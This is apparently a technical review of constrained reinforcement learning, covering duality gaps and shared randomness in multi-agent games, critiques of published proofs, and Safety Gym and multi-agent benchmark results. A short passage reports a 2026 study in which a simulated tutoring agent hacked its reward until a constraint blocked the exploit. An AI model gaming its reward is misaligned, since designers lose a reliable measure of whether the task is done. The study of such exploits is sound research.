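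When the robots in this game train with multipliers, they alternate between always choosing A and always choosing B. Each policy leaves one ward without beds, so training never produces a policy that meets both requirements.

Sometimes independent agents can't meet the requirements. Suppose the hospital keeps the 10% limit on collisions at the crossing and also requires each robot to go at least 40% of the time. Robots that randomise independently then collide at least 16% of the time, so no product policy is feasible, though a traffic light would meet both requirements. The multipliers don't keep growing, which would be the usual warning sign of an impossible limit, because a loop that alternates between "only the first goes" and "only the second goes" meets every requirement on average.

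Chen and colleagues also show where the difficulty enters the mathematics. For one agent, the occupancy measure ρ has to meet only linear conditions. For two independent agents it must also satisfy, in every state s and for every pair of actions a¹ and a²,

$$\rho(s,a^1,a^2)\,\rho(s)=\rho(s,a^1)\,\rho(s,a^2)$$

Here ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, and ρ(s,a¹) is the share of time spent in state s with the first agent taking action a¹. The equation requires the two agents' choices to be independent given the state. It multiplies unknowns by each other, so the average of two solutions need not be a solution, and the argument from convexity fails. Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that solves problems with such conditions in polynomial time. The problem is easy by comparison for a team without limits or a single agent with limits.

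### Sharing randomness in practice

Shared randomness is a modest requirement. If both robots can see a traffic light, the light is part of the state, and policies that respond to it are product policies. The gap therefore depends on what the agents can observe. Engineers could also load the same list of random numbers into every robot before deployment, which would let the robots coordinate without sending messages as long as they all stayed at the same position in the list. If two robots used the list as a traffic light and one slipped by a single position, they would collide in a quarter of all steps.

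When agents have separate rewards, they also need a reason to follow the signal. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) uses a referee that draws a joint action and recommends to each agent its part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying its recommendation while the others follow theirs. The shared coin in the two-agent game meets this condition. An agent told to play 2 knows that the other will also play 2, and disobeying would lower the reward from 4 to 2.

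Shared randomness also matters when a team draws its final policy at random from all the rounds of a primal-dual method. This works only if every agent loads its policy from the same round. Suppose both agents in the two-agent game played 1 in half the rounds and both played 2 in the other half. If they draw the same round, they earn 3.5 on average. If each draws its own round, they average 2.75, less than they would get by always playing 1. At the crossing, separate draws could turn a set of collision-free rounds into a policy with a 25% collision rate.

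### A paper that finds no gap

Feng, Dorothy and Fu came to the opposite conclusion in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (2025). They state that the duality gap is zero in potential games with a shared limit if a form of Slater's condition holds, namely that, whatever the other agents do, each agent can bring the expected cost below the limit by some fixed margin.

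The two-agent game satisfies this condition because either agent can bring the cost to zero by playing 1, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The theorem therefore implies a gap of zero, but the actual gap is 0.41, so the theorem can't be right for independent agents.

The proof describes each joint policy by the probabilities of all the sequences of states and actions it produces, and its error is to assume that the set of these descriptions is convex. The set is convex when agents share randomness, but not when they act independently, because no pair of independent policies can produce the shared coin's equal mixture of "both play 1" and "both play 2". Feng and colleagues define an equilibrium as a product policy, in which the agents act independently. They adapted their proof from work by Chen, Ma and Zhou on correlated equilibria, where the assumption is reasonable because agents may share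 randomness.

The mistake damages the algorithm less than one might expect, because the later steps of the convergence proof use duality for only one agent at a time, with the other agents' policies held fixed. This is a one-agent problem, so its duality gap is zero.

Their test for the Slater condition sets up a game for each agent, in which that agent tries to lower the shared cost and all the others, acting as a single opponent, try to raise it. If the agent can still keep the cost below the limit, it can do so however its teammates behave. Efficient algorithms exist for two-player games of this kind. A designer might want to run the test whatever algorithm she plans to use, since an agent that fails it can end up over the limit because of what its teammates do.

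### Learning by taking turns

Alatur and colleagues avoid the gap by letting only one agent change its policy at a time. Their algorithm, coordinate ascent, starts from a joint policy within the limit. In each round, every agent works out its best policy within the limit, assuming the others keep theirs. The agent with the largest improvement then adopts its new policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can improve by more than a small amount.

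Each agent's task is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, which has no duality gap, so the agent can solve it with a primal-dual method. Every improvement also raises the potential Φ, which is bounded above, so the algorithm reaches an ε-equilibrium within 2nH/ε rounds, where n is the number of agents, H is the number of steps per episode and each reward is at most 1. With two agents, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is 400 rounds.

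The agents have to stay within the limit after every round. Alatur and colleagues warn that if an agent's method returns policies that exceed the limit even slightly, the team can get stuck at a joint policy that breaks the limit and is not an equilibrium. The agents also need a feasible policy to start from. With a single limit, they can find one by minimising the cost alone, because a lowest-cost policy can be deterministic and therefore a product policy. With several limits, finding a feasible start may be hard.

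The algorithm guarantees only an equilibrium, and the two-agent game shows how weak this guarantee can be. Three deterministic joint policies have zero cost: both agents play 1, or either one plays 2 while the other plays 1. Coordinate ascent from any of these ends with a reward of 3. If both agents start by playing 1, neither can improve alone and the algorithm stops immediately. If they start with different actions, they end up either both playing 1, or with one always playing 2 and the other playing 2 half the time.

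The order of moves can also decide which agent ends up with the lower probability. Suppose both agents start at a probability of 0.6 and the first agent moves. It raises its probability to 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, which uses up the whole allowance, so the second agent stays at 0.6. If the second agent had moved instead, the two probabilities would be swapped. The algorithm breaks such ties arbitrarily.

When the agents don't know the transition probabilities, Alatur and colleagues give two bounds on the number of samples needed with a single limit. The first applies if the agents have a simulator that they can start in any state. In this bound, ζ is the margin below the limit that every agent can secure whatever the others do. The second applies if the agents can only learn by acting and must explore safely. Here they use DOPE, the one-agent algorithm whose guarantee covers training, and assume that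 the learning agent always has a policy with an expected cost below the limit by a margin c.

| | Simulator | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Main terms of the bound | H⁸/(ε³ζ²) | H¹⁰/(ε⁵c²) |
| Factor if ε is half as large | 8 | 32 |
| Factor if episodes are twice as long | 256 | 1,024 |
| Factor if the margin is half as large | 4 | 4 |

The full bounds also grow with the number of agents, the number of states and the sum of the agents' action counts. The sum helps with large teams because it grows much more slowly than the number of joint actions. Ten robots with four actions each have about a million joint actions, but their action counts add up to only 40. However, the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of robots, and the bound for safe exploration contains the square of the number of states.

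These bounds require far more samples than a real robot could collect. For two agents with four actions each, 10 joint states, 10 steps, a margin of 1 and an error of a tenth of the highest possible return, the bound is about 16 billion samples with a simulator and 16 trillion with safe exploration, ignoring constants and logarithms. "Safe" again refers only to the expected cost of each policy.

### Learning at the same time

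Taking turns is slow and requires someone to organise it, but agents that learn at the same time can jointly break a limit that each respects on its own. Suppose both agents in the two-agent game start at 0.6 and move to 0.83. Each agent's new policy would be within the limit if the other had stayed at 0.6, but together they have an average cost of 0.69, which exceeds it.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) proposes an algorithm in which each agent improves its own policy without taking turns. According to Feng and colleagues, it is a proximal method, which discourages large steps away from the current policy, and its update rule keeps the policies the agents run within the limit. It needs a feasible policy to start from. Feng and colleagues give its sample bound as ε⁻⁵, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 32. Coordinate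 ascent with safe exploration has the same power of ε in its bound, so learning at the same time does not make the bound grow faster as the error shrinks. Feng and colleagues also cite a lower bound of ε⁻² and leave open how much of the difference better algorithms could remove.

Chen and colleagues offer a method for teams that uses no multipliers, so the duality gap does not affect it. In each round, the agents estimate how well the team meets its requirements. If the team misses one by more than a small tolerance, every agent updates its policy to improve on that requirement. Otherwise, every agent updates its policy to increase the reward.

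A different error takes its place, because each agent judges its actions assuming that its teammates will keep behaving as they do now. It therefore sees only its own part of the effect of a joint action. Chen and colleagues call the largest difference between the full effect and the sum of these parts the advantage gap. The gap is zero if the long-run value of a joint action splits into one part per agent. The cost of a collision doesn't split this way, so the error arises in exactly the kind of problem that needs a shared limit. The bound on violation also divides the gap by (1 − γ)², which multiplies it by 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

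Neither approach is better in every case. In the bed-carrying game, the method without multipliers came close to the best independent policy from every start that Chen and colleagues tried. It met both requirements after about 2,500 updates, while the multiplier loop never met both. Chen and colleagues then changed the game so that only ward A brings a reward and the robots must choose the same ward in at least 90% of runs. The multiplier loop finds the best policy, in which both robots always choose A, in its first round. The other method fails if the robots' probabilities of choosing A add up to one at the start, for example if each robot tosses a fair coin. The robots then never choose the same ward in more than half of their runs.

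This failure is less serious than it sounds, because it depends on exact calculations that keep the two probabilities adding up to one. Estimation errors in real training would probably push the robots off this line. The failure still shows that a requirement to coordinate can leave each agent without any useful direction of its own, since if one robot picks each ward half the time, it makes no difference which ward the other picks.

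### What multipliers can still guarantee

Researchers used Lagrange multipliers in multi-agent learning before anyone had checked whether the duality gap was zero. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the single-agent primal-dual approach to a team with shared limits. Alatur and colleagues note that such methods did well in experiments on teams but lacked guarantees.

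Later analyses give weaker guarantees than the one-agent theory. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) allows for a positive duality gap and studies how feasible and how good the point its algorithm converges to is. Ying and others developed a scalable method for general utilities, which are objectives and limits that can be nonlinear functions of the occupancy measure. Chen and colleagues object that its guarantee covers only convergence to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. In the two-agent game, p = q = 1/3 is such a point. It is well within the limit, but the agents would earn more by always playing 1.

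Chen and colleagues give their own bound for a primal-dual loop that draws its final policy at random from all rounds. They claim that the loss in return shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. They also claim that the average violation, counting only amounts over the limit and weighted by the largest permitted multiplier, shrinks at the same rate down to twice the duality gap.

The bound on the excess can't hold as stated. For a single agent the gap is zero, so the bound would force the average excess to vanish. But the oscillating two-action robot breaks its limit in one round out of four forever, even with a smaller step size. The proof compares the learned multipliers with a reference multiplier that must stay fixed in the sum over all rounds, but the last step chooses a new one for each round. Feng and colleagues take the same step in their proof, so their bound on violation has the same problem.

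Another response is to treat the whole sequence of policies as the solution. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) defines a Lagrangian game without limits, in which every agent's reward includes the costs weighted by the current multipliers. The agents repeatedly solve this game and then update the multipliers. The paper presents the resulting sequence of joint policies as a nonstationary equilibrium, in which the policies keep changing over time, and claims that it meets the limits with probability one. It assumes that some other algorithm can find an equilibrium of each Lagrangian game.

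This can work well in the two-agent game. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0.1, the step size is 1 and the agents always play the best joint policy for the current multiplier. They both play 2 in the first two rounds, which raises the multiplier to 1.1. From then on they alternate between both playing 1 and both playing 2. Their average reward approaches 3.5 and their average cost approaches 0.5, the same as with a shared coin. The agents don't need a coin because they both see the same multiplier and can switch together as it rises and falls.

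One drawback is that every other round has twice the permitted cost. The other is that an equilibrium of the Lagrangian game need not be its best joint policy. Both agents playing 1 is an equilibrium at every multiplier, so if the algorithm that solves each game returns it, the agents keep playing it and earn 3 forever.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to games where each agent has its own limits and multipliers and updates the multipliers from local observations. This removes the need for a central multiplier, and the paper again reports convergence to a feasible, nonstationary equilibrium. But separate multipliers might also remove the common signal. If two agents' multipliers cross the switching point at different times, one agent will play 1 while the other plays 2, which gives the lowest reward in the two-agent game.

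The results so far mostly concern agents whose interests are at least partly aligned. In *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) study a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players don't know the transition probabilities, and the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm plans optimistically and uses a multiplier for the limit, and its bounds on regret and total violation both grow as the square root of the number of episodes. Ding and colleagues describe it as the first provably efficient online algorithm for constrained Markov games. However, it applies only when each player's state changes solely through that player's own actions, which rules out two robots that block each other's way. All these results are for limits that hold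 on average, whereas *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* treats equilibria under limits that hold at every step.

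## Experiments with one agent: violations during and after training

Most theoretical guarantees assume few states or exact knowledge of each policy's cost. Neither assumption holds for a neural network that steers a robot, so only experiments can show how well it keeps to a limit. Researchers commonly run single-agent experiments in Safety Gym, the simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019, or in its extended successor, Safety Gymnasium.

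### Safety Gym in 2019

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels and has to coordinate them for every movement. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do the tasks. The tasks are to reach a series of goal positions (Goal), press whichever button lights up (Button) and push a box to a series of positions (Push).

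The robots have to avoid danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path. In the experiments, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Touching a vase therefore counts the same as a step inside a danger zone, and doing both at once still gives a cost of 1.

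Each combination of robot and task has one version with some unsafe objects (level 1) and one with many (level 2), for a total of 18 constrained environments. Researchers can use another nine, which have no unsafe objects, to check that an algorithm can learn the task at all.

Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 unsafe steps on average per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per environment. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore the cost. Their "Lagrangian" versions add a multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) works out a safe step at each update. To average over all 18 environments, the researchers divided each score by PPO's score in the same environment:

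| Algorithm | Return | Violation by the final policy | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The violation column counts only cost above the limit. If PPO ends training with an average cost of 125 in some environment, which is 100 above the limit, a score of 0.026 means an average cost of 27.6 and a score of 0.593 means 84.3.

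The two Lagrangian methods bring the cost close to the limit but lose between two thirds and three quarters of the return. CPO keeps most of the return, but more than half of the excess cost remains. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so they judge CPO the worst of the three constrained methods. They attribute its poor result to approximation errors, and note that Achiam and colleagues found the opposite in 2017. The comparison is slightly unfair to CPO because it leaves out the learned danger estimate that served as a safety margin in most of the 2017 experiments.

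The averages also combine very different results across levels and robots. TRPO-Lagrangian's return is 0.509 at level 1 and 0.153 at level 2. It is 0.565 with Point, 0.374 with Car and 0.054 with Doggo, while PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo rounds to zero. Both methods keep Doggo's violation near 0.02, but a robot that barely does its task has little opportunity to violate constraints. Doggo can learn to walk, since it earns high returns without a limit. It also trained for ten times as many steps as the other robots, so more training alone did not solve the problem.

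### What a low final violation leaves out

The cost rate is an average over the whole of training. A run that exactly meets the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025, which adds up to 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps, or 2.5 million over Doggo's 100 million. These unsafe steps can be unevenly spread. A run of 10,000 episodes has the same cost rate if its first 1,000 average a cost of 100 and the rest average 16.7.

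PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.245, which means it took about a quarter as many unsafe steps during training as an agent that ignored safety. The limit permits some unsafe steps. In an environment where PPO averages a cost of 125 throughout training, a run exactly at the limit would score 0.2. The cost rate doesn't take the limit into account, so the score cannot show how many training episodes exceeded it.

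Ray and colleagues explain that these algorithms keep causing accidents because they learn only from recent experience, so they have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. The researchers therefore recommend methods that reuse stored experience or learn a model of the environment.

The *Case Study* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, plots the rewards and costs of training episodes for seven algorithms. It compares them in two overlapping groups of four, each on four tasks with 10 million steps and five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned the highest rewards in their group, but their costs fluctuated widely, especially PPO-Lagrangian's. P3O, which caps its multiplier, earned slightly less and exceeded the cost limit less often. PCPO was also more cautious than CPO.

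In the other group, replacing PPO-Lagrangian's ordinary multiplier with the PID rule markedly reduced the largest violations. This supports the control-theory explanation of the oscillation. PPOSaute, an algorithm whose policy receives the remaining budget as an input, also had smaller extremes and a safer spread of costs.

The plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which is a serious flaw in a study of extremes. For the robot with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40, the standard deviation is about 156, so each disaster is more than six standard deviations above the mean. The filter would remove every disaster, and the robot would appear perfectly safe. The curves are useful for comparing ordinary fluctuations, but they can't rule out rare disasters.

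### Limiting the excess in each episode

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, from June 2026, tries to control cost in single episodes as well as on average. Its agent, UCP, limits the expected amount by which cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the robot has 5 units of budget left and an action leads to a future cost of either 0 or 8, with equal probability. The average future cost is 4, which would satisfy a limit on average cost. The expected excess is 1.5, so UCP counts the action as a violation.

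For each training episode, the program draws a budget between 0 and 30. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, alongside the robot's sensor readings. Separate neural networks predict the distributions of future reward and future cost, each as 100 quantiles. The agent uses the cost quantiles to estimate the expected excess of each action, and the policy maximises expected reward minus a multiplier times this excess. Each of the 31 possible budgets has its own multiplier, which rises when episodes given that budget exceed it. The agent also learns from stored experience, as recommended in the 2019 benchmark.

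UCP's theory requires a discounted running total, in which the remaining budget grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. With γ = 0.99, an unused budget of 25 grows to about 3,800 after 500 steps, so it hardly restrains the robot from then on. UCP instead uses an ordinary running total, which works much better. In Hopper, a one-legged running task with this discount factor, the average cost at a budget of 25 was 21.7 with the ordinary total and 253 with the discounted one. The version with the ordinary total has no proof, and the paper acknowledges the lack of theoretical analysis.

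The experiments cover 22 Safety Gymnasium tasks. In 16 of them Point or Car has to navigate among hazards, and in the other six a simulated body has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The researchers trained each agent five times and tested each trained policy on 1,000 episodes. On CarGoal1, in which Car has to reach goals at level 1, three versions of the agent gave these results at a budget of 25:

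| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit on average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 | 6.7 |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 | 0.6 |
| UCP trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 | 0.06 |

The last column is derived from the two before it. UCP cuts the average excess by about 90% and the return by 9%. Training for a single budget reduces the excess further but also lowers the return more. Neither version meets its own constraint, which allows an average excess of only one millionth, so the constraint here pushes the agent strongly towards safety but doesn't guarantee it.

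On the 16 navigation tasks, between 0.2% and 20.5% of UCP's episodes exceed the budget. This share is lower than with the ordinary limit on every task except CarCircle2. On Ant, a speed task with a four-legged body, 39.5% of UCP's episodes exceed the budget, but these average only 27.6. A policy can therefore exceed the budget often but by a small amount.

### Where UCP's advantage comes from

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* claims that UCP beats seven established methods by a large margin on all 16 navigation tasks. The margin is large on some tasks, such as CarPush1, where UCP has a return of 11.3 and none of the others exceeds 1.0. On PointCircle2, however, UCP scores 43.1 and the best of the others scores 42.3. On CarGoal1, UCP scores 33.3 and the best safe method it was compared with scores 18.7, but the paper notes that an older model-based method had reached 29.1 within the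 limit.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the underlying learning algorithm, while the new constraint mainly makes the agent safer. The version with an ordinary limit on average cost shares UCP's distributional networks and several other improvements. It earns a higher return than UCP on 13 of the 16 navigation tasks, but its average cost exceeds 25 on 11 of the 16.

A designer could also make the ordinary version safer by giving it a stricter limit. With a limit of 5, it does better than UCP with a budget of 25 on both level 1 Goal tasks:

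| Task | Ordinary limit of 5: return | Average cost | UCP, budget of 25: return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.8 | 4.2 | 25.4 | 12.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 35.5 | 5.6 | 33.3 | 11.0 |

The researchers tested whether a stricter limit would explain UCP's results, but only with PPOSaute. At a budget of 5, PPOSaute's cost fell on every task, but on the navigation tasks its returns stayed poor and its average cost still exceeded the budget. The researchers' own ordinary version is a more informative comparison because it differs less from UCP. The tables of single-episode costs cover only a budget of 25, so they do not show whether the stricter average limit would also prevent bad episodes.

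This alternative fails on harder tasks and at the tightest limits. With an ordinary limit of 5 on PointGoal2, the agent has a return of −0.4 and an average cost of 15.4. With a limit of zero on CarGoal1, it has a return of −0.1, whereas UCP has a return of 26.2 and an average cost of 1.5. UCP also needs only one training run for all budgets, so a designer can see how much return a larger budget would add before choosing one. On CarGoal1, raising the budget from 0 to 5 adds 3.9 to the return, but raising it from 15 to 25 adds only 1.1.

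The researchers also tested separate budgets for different hazards, which the usual Safety Gymnasium score adds into one cost. On CarGoal2, three budgets of 15 each, for entering danger zones, touching vases and moving vases, gave a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. UCP with a single budget of 25 gave a return of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. When the designer relaxed only the budget for danger zones, the robot entered them more often without disturbing the vases more. Separate budgets matter outside the benchmark because people rarely regard different harms as interchangeable.

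### A limit of zero

*SB-TRPO*, from December 2025, sets the cost limit to zero and measures the share of episodes with no unsafe step. Before each update, its algorithm computes the largest cost reduction it could achieve, then tries to raise the reward while achieving at least 75% of that reduction. Requiring 100% would turn the method into CPO, which under a zero limit often makes updates that only reduce cost. In measurements on Car's Circle task, most of CPO's updates had no effect on the reward or worked against it.

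The experiments use seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million steps and five seeds each. On Car's Circle task and the two speed tasks, at least 98% of episodes were completely safe. On the four harder tasks, all at level 2, the method was much less reliable. The table compares it with whichever of ten established methods had the most safe episodes:

| Task | *SB-TRPO*: safe episodes | Return | Average cost | Safest other method: safe episodes | Return |
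|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 79% | 0.43 | 8 | 84% | −0.57 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.53 | 14 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 2.4 | 18 | 88% | −2.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 2.1 | 18 | 89% | −2.1 |

The safest methods fail at the task, while the new method makes modest progress but has accidents in a fifth to a third of episodes. On Point Goal, 32% of episodes are unsafe and the average cost across all episodes is 18, so unsafe episodes average about 56 unsafe steps. That average cost is below the usual Safety Gymnasium limit of 25, and this robot would count as safe on all seven tasks in a benchmark that reported only average cost.

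The theory behind *SB-TRPO* predicts zero cost and the best possible safe return for any demand below 100%, but it assumes finitely many states and exact updates. In the experiments, raising the demand from 60% to 90% made more episodes safe but lowered the return, and the trade-off was nearly linear. The designer must now choose a demand instead of a cost limit, and nobody can say in advance which value gives an acceptable accident rate. The paper recommends adding other safeguards once the robot is in use.

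### Comparing results across papers

UCP appears to do better than *SB-TRPO* on some of the same tasks. With a budget of 5, it has a return of 3.9 and an average cost of 4.4 on PointGoal2, and a return of 5.7 and an average cost of 3.6 on CarGoal2. It also used 3 million steps, compared with 20 million for *SB-TRPO*. The comparison is only suggestive, because the papers differ in their software, network sizes and test procedures, and UCP's results do not include the share of episodes with zero cost.

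The amount of data also affects which method looks best. PPO and TRPO discard their data after each update, while UCP reuses its data many times. A comparison at 3 million steps therefore favours methods that reuse data. This is fair if every step takes time on a real robot, but less relevant if a designer can run thousands of simulations in parallel and wants the best policy at the end. A benchmark should therefore compare methods at several lengths of training.

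*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* also notes that some researchers change the simulator's time step or switch off the random layouts, and that both changes can greatly affect returns and costs. As a result, two papers can report scores on a task with the same name that are not comparable.

### Problems the benchmarks do not contain

In Safety Gym, the cost function records every event that the designers regard as unsafe, so the robots never face a danger that it misses, but critics of constrained reinforcement learning worry most about such omissions. The rewards also describe the tasks reasonably well.

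A 2026 study of simulated tutoring examined reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. A constraint reduced the hacking from near certainty to near zero, while the return fell from 0.999 to 0.600. The lower return does not necessarily mean worse teaching, because a reward that an agent can earn by hacking does not measure teaching. The result shows that a constraint can block an exploit that the designer can measure, at least in a small environment. It provides no evidence about exploits that nobody has thought of, or about a tutor that talks to real pupils.

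### Weaknesses in the experimental designs

Three or five seeds give only a rough idea of how much training runs differ. On PointPush1, UCP's return is 15.6 with a 95% confidence interval of ±4.4. On PointCircle1, the version with an ordinary limit of 25 has an average cost of 54.9 with an interval of ±79.9, so some runs must have been far worse than others. A hospital that buys a robot gets the policy from one run, and the average over five runs does not show whether that run was one of the worse ones.

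Many experiments also use a single limit. Later papers adopted the limit of 25 from the 2019 experiments, but methods that work well at 25 can fail at other values. *OmniSafe* found that the CUP algorithm kept most costs below the limit. In *SB-TRPO*, which used a limit of zero and harder tasks, CUP completed only 15% of Point Goal episodes safely.

That second result may be unfair to CUP and the other established methods, because the researchers kept a software library's default settings for them. When the limit is zero, a multiplier can never decrease, so its starting value and step size matter much more than usual. *SB-TRPO* describes this sensitivity, and a fair test would have tuned both settings for a limit of zero. When the researchers raised the limit to 15, the established methods became less safe on the easier tasks, roughly in line with the new limit, without gaining much more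 reward.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* tuned the competing methods, but it gave UCP another advantage on the six speed tasks. The researchers tried four budgets after training and reported the one with the highest return among those with an average cost below 25. On Ant they chose a budget of zero, which gave a return of 3,290, compared with 3,089 at a budget of 25. Selecting a budget this way is realistic if a designer can test budgets before using the robot, but she should then confirm the chosen budget on new episodes.

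A low average cost can hide rare disasters. One variant in the same paper has an average cost of 4.5 on PointCircle2 and exceeds the budget of 25 in only 0.2% of episodes, but the average cost in those episodes is about 300. The researchers could see this because they tested 5,000 episodes in total. If a policy has a disaster in one episode out of 1,000, a test of 50 episodes will miss it 95% of the time, and a test of 1,000 episodes will miss it 37% of the time.

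The most important gap concerns violations during training. Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate in 2019 so that papers would report how many unsafe events an agent caused while learning. *SB-TRPO* leaves safe exploration out of its scope, and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* reports costs only for trained policies. UCP needs fewer steps than older methods, so it might also cause fewer accidents during training. But it trains with budgets of up to 30 and starts without knowing which actions are dangerous, so the total could still be high. Adding up the costs the simulator already returns at each training step would settle the question.

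## Experiments with teams under an average limit

A learning method for a team has to control how several agents' updates together affect cost. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) proposed two methods for this in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*: MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Later studies use them as baselines. Both are for teams in which the agents share a reward but each has its own costs and average limits.

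### Updating one agent at a time

In both methods, the team runs its current joint policy for a number of episodes, and the agents then update their policies one at a time in random order. The first agent looks for a policy that would raise the team's return if its teammates kept theirs. The second does the same but allows for the first agent's change by giving more weight to recorded steps in which the first agent took an action that its new policy favours. Each later agent allows for the changes of all the agents before it.

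This works because the advantage of a joint action, meaning the extra return it brings over the team's usual behaviour, is exactly the sum of one term per agent. Each term takes the earlier agents' actions as given. At the hospital crossing, the first robot's decision to go changes the value of going for the second robot, which can respond because it updates second.

In MACPO, each agent makes a Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) update for its own costs, with the same cost-reducing recovery step as CPO if the update breaks a limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead gives each of an agent's costs a multiplier and subtracts the weighted costs from the advantage. Each agent takes five gradient steps per update, and a clipping rule keeps its policy near the old one. MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to program than MACPO and needs less computation per update.

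### The guarantee and the practical algorithm

Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm never lowers the return and meets every limit at every iteration. The proof rests on a bound for agent i's cost after all n agents have updated:

$$J_c^i(\bar\pi)\;\le\;J_c^i(\pi)+L^i(\bar\pi^i)+\nu\sum_{h=1}^{n}D_h,\qquad \nu=\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here π and π̄ are the old and new joint policies, and Lⁱ is the predicted change in cost from agent i's own update. D_h is the largest KL divergence in any state between agent h's old and new policies, so the last term allows for any effect of the teammates' changes. In the idealised algorithm, each agent leaves room under its limit for the changes that earlier agents have made, and keeps its own change small enough not to push any other agent over its limit.

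These steps would be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600. If a teammate is one unit below its limit, an agent may change its policy by a divergence of at most 0.000025. If the teammate is exactly at its limit, the agent cannot change its policy at all. In the experiments on simulated walking robots, Gu and colleagues allow a divergence of 0.0065, about 260 times as much, and they average the divergence over states instead of taking the largest value.

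The practical algorithm also drops the term for teammates. When an agent updates, its reward estimate accounts for the changes made by the agents that updated before it, but its estimate of its own cost assumes that all its teammates still follow their old policies. Suppose each robot at the crossing goes 30% of the time, so that they collide in 9% of steps, and the limit is 10%. The first robot calculates that it can go one third of the time. The second makes the same calculation from the same data, and afterwards they collide in 11% of steps. Both changes fit inside a trust region of 0.0065, so nothing corrects the excess until the next round. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations can produce a policy that breaks a limit, and they rely on the cost-reducing step to repair it.

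The proof assumes that the starting joint policy already meets every limit, but the experiments start from policies that may not. Gu and colleagues report that both methods quickly learn to meet the limits and then stay within them. This is a good result, but weaker than meeting them at every iteration. MACPO's cost falls steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian can exceed the limit early in training, which they attribute to too few gradient steps. They publish curves from five seeds but do not report the total number of violations before the curves settled.

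MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO. Neither beat HAPPO, an unconstrained method that also updates agents in turn, on any task, but HAPPO broke the limits by a wide margin.

### One robot divided among several agents

The test tasks come from extended versions of MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and Robosuite, a set of tasks for robot arms. In nearly all of them, the agents control parts of one machine. Ant 4×2 is a four-legged robot whose four agents control two joints each. In HalfCheetah 2×3, two agents control a two-legged runner. In one version of a task with two robot arms, 14 agents control one joint each.

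Ant has a cost of 1 for each step when its body is within 1.8 metres of a corridor wall or has toppled over. HalfCheetah has a cost of 1 whenever it is within 9 metres of a moving obstacle. The cost limits range from 0.2 for Ant to 30 for the two-armed task.

These tasks show whether several controllers can learn to move one body safely, which matters for modular robots and for arms whose joints can no longer communicate. But the tasks leave out much of what makes a shared limit difficult. All parts of the robot reach the wall together, so their costs coincide. One leg can't wait while another crosses, and no leg has its own destination. Success on Ant is therefore weak evidence that a method would work for two delivery robots in a corridor.

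### Learning from imagined episodes

Both methods need millions of interactions, and each interaction can add cost. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) let the agents do most of their learning in a world model, a simulator that the program learns from experience. Their method, CA-MAMBA, adds cost predictions to MAMBA, an earlier world model for teams.

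After each real episode, the program trains the world model on stored episodes. Every agent has a network that summarises what it has observed so far, and the agents exchange messages about their previous actions and internal states. From these summaries the model predicts the next state, the reward and each agent's cost. The agents then practise on imagined sequences with 14 steps of reward and cost, and they update their policies to favour actions with a high value of

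$$A=A_r-\beta A_c$$

where A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages and β is the multiplier. The program first rescales both advantages to the same spread, so β = 1 gives reward and cost equal weight. Shmueli and Shperberg call this price parity.

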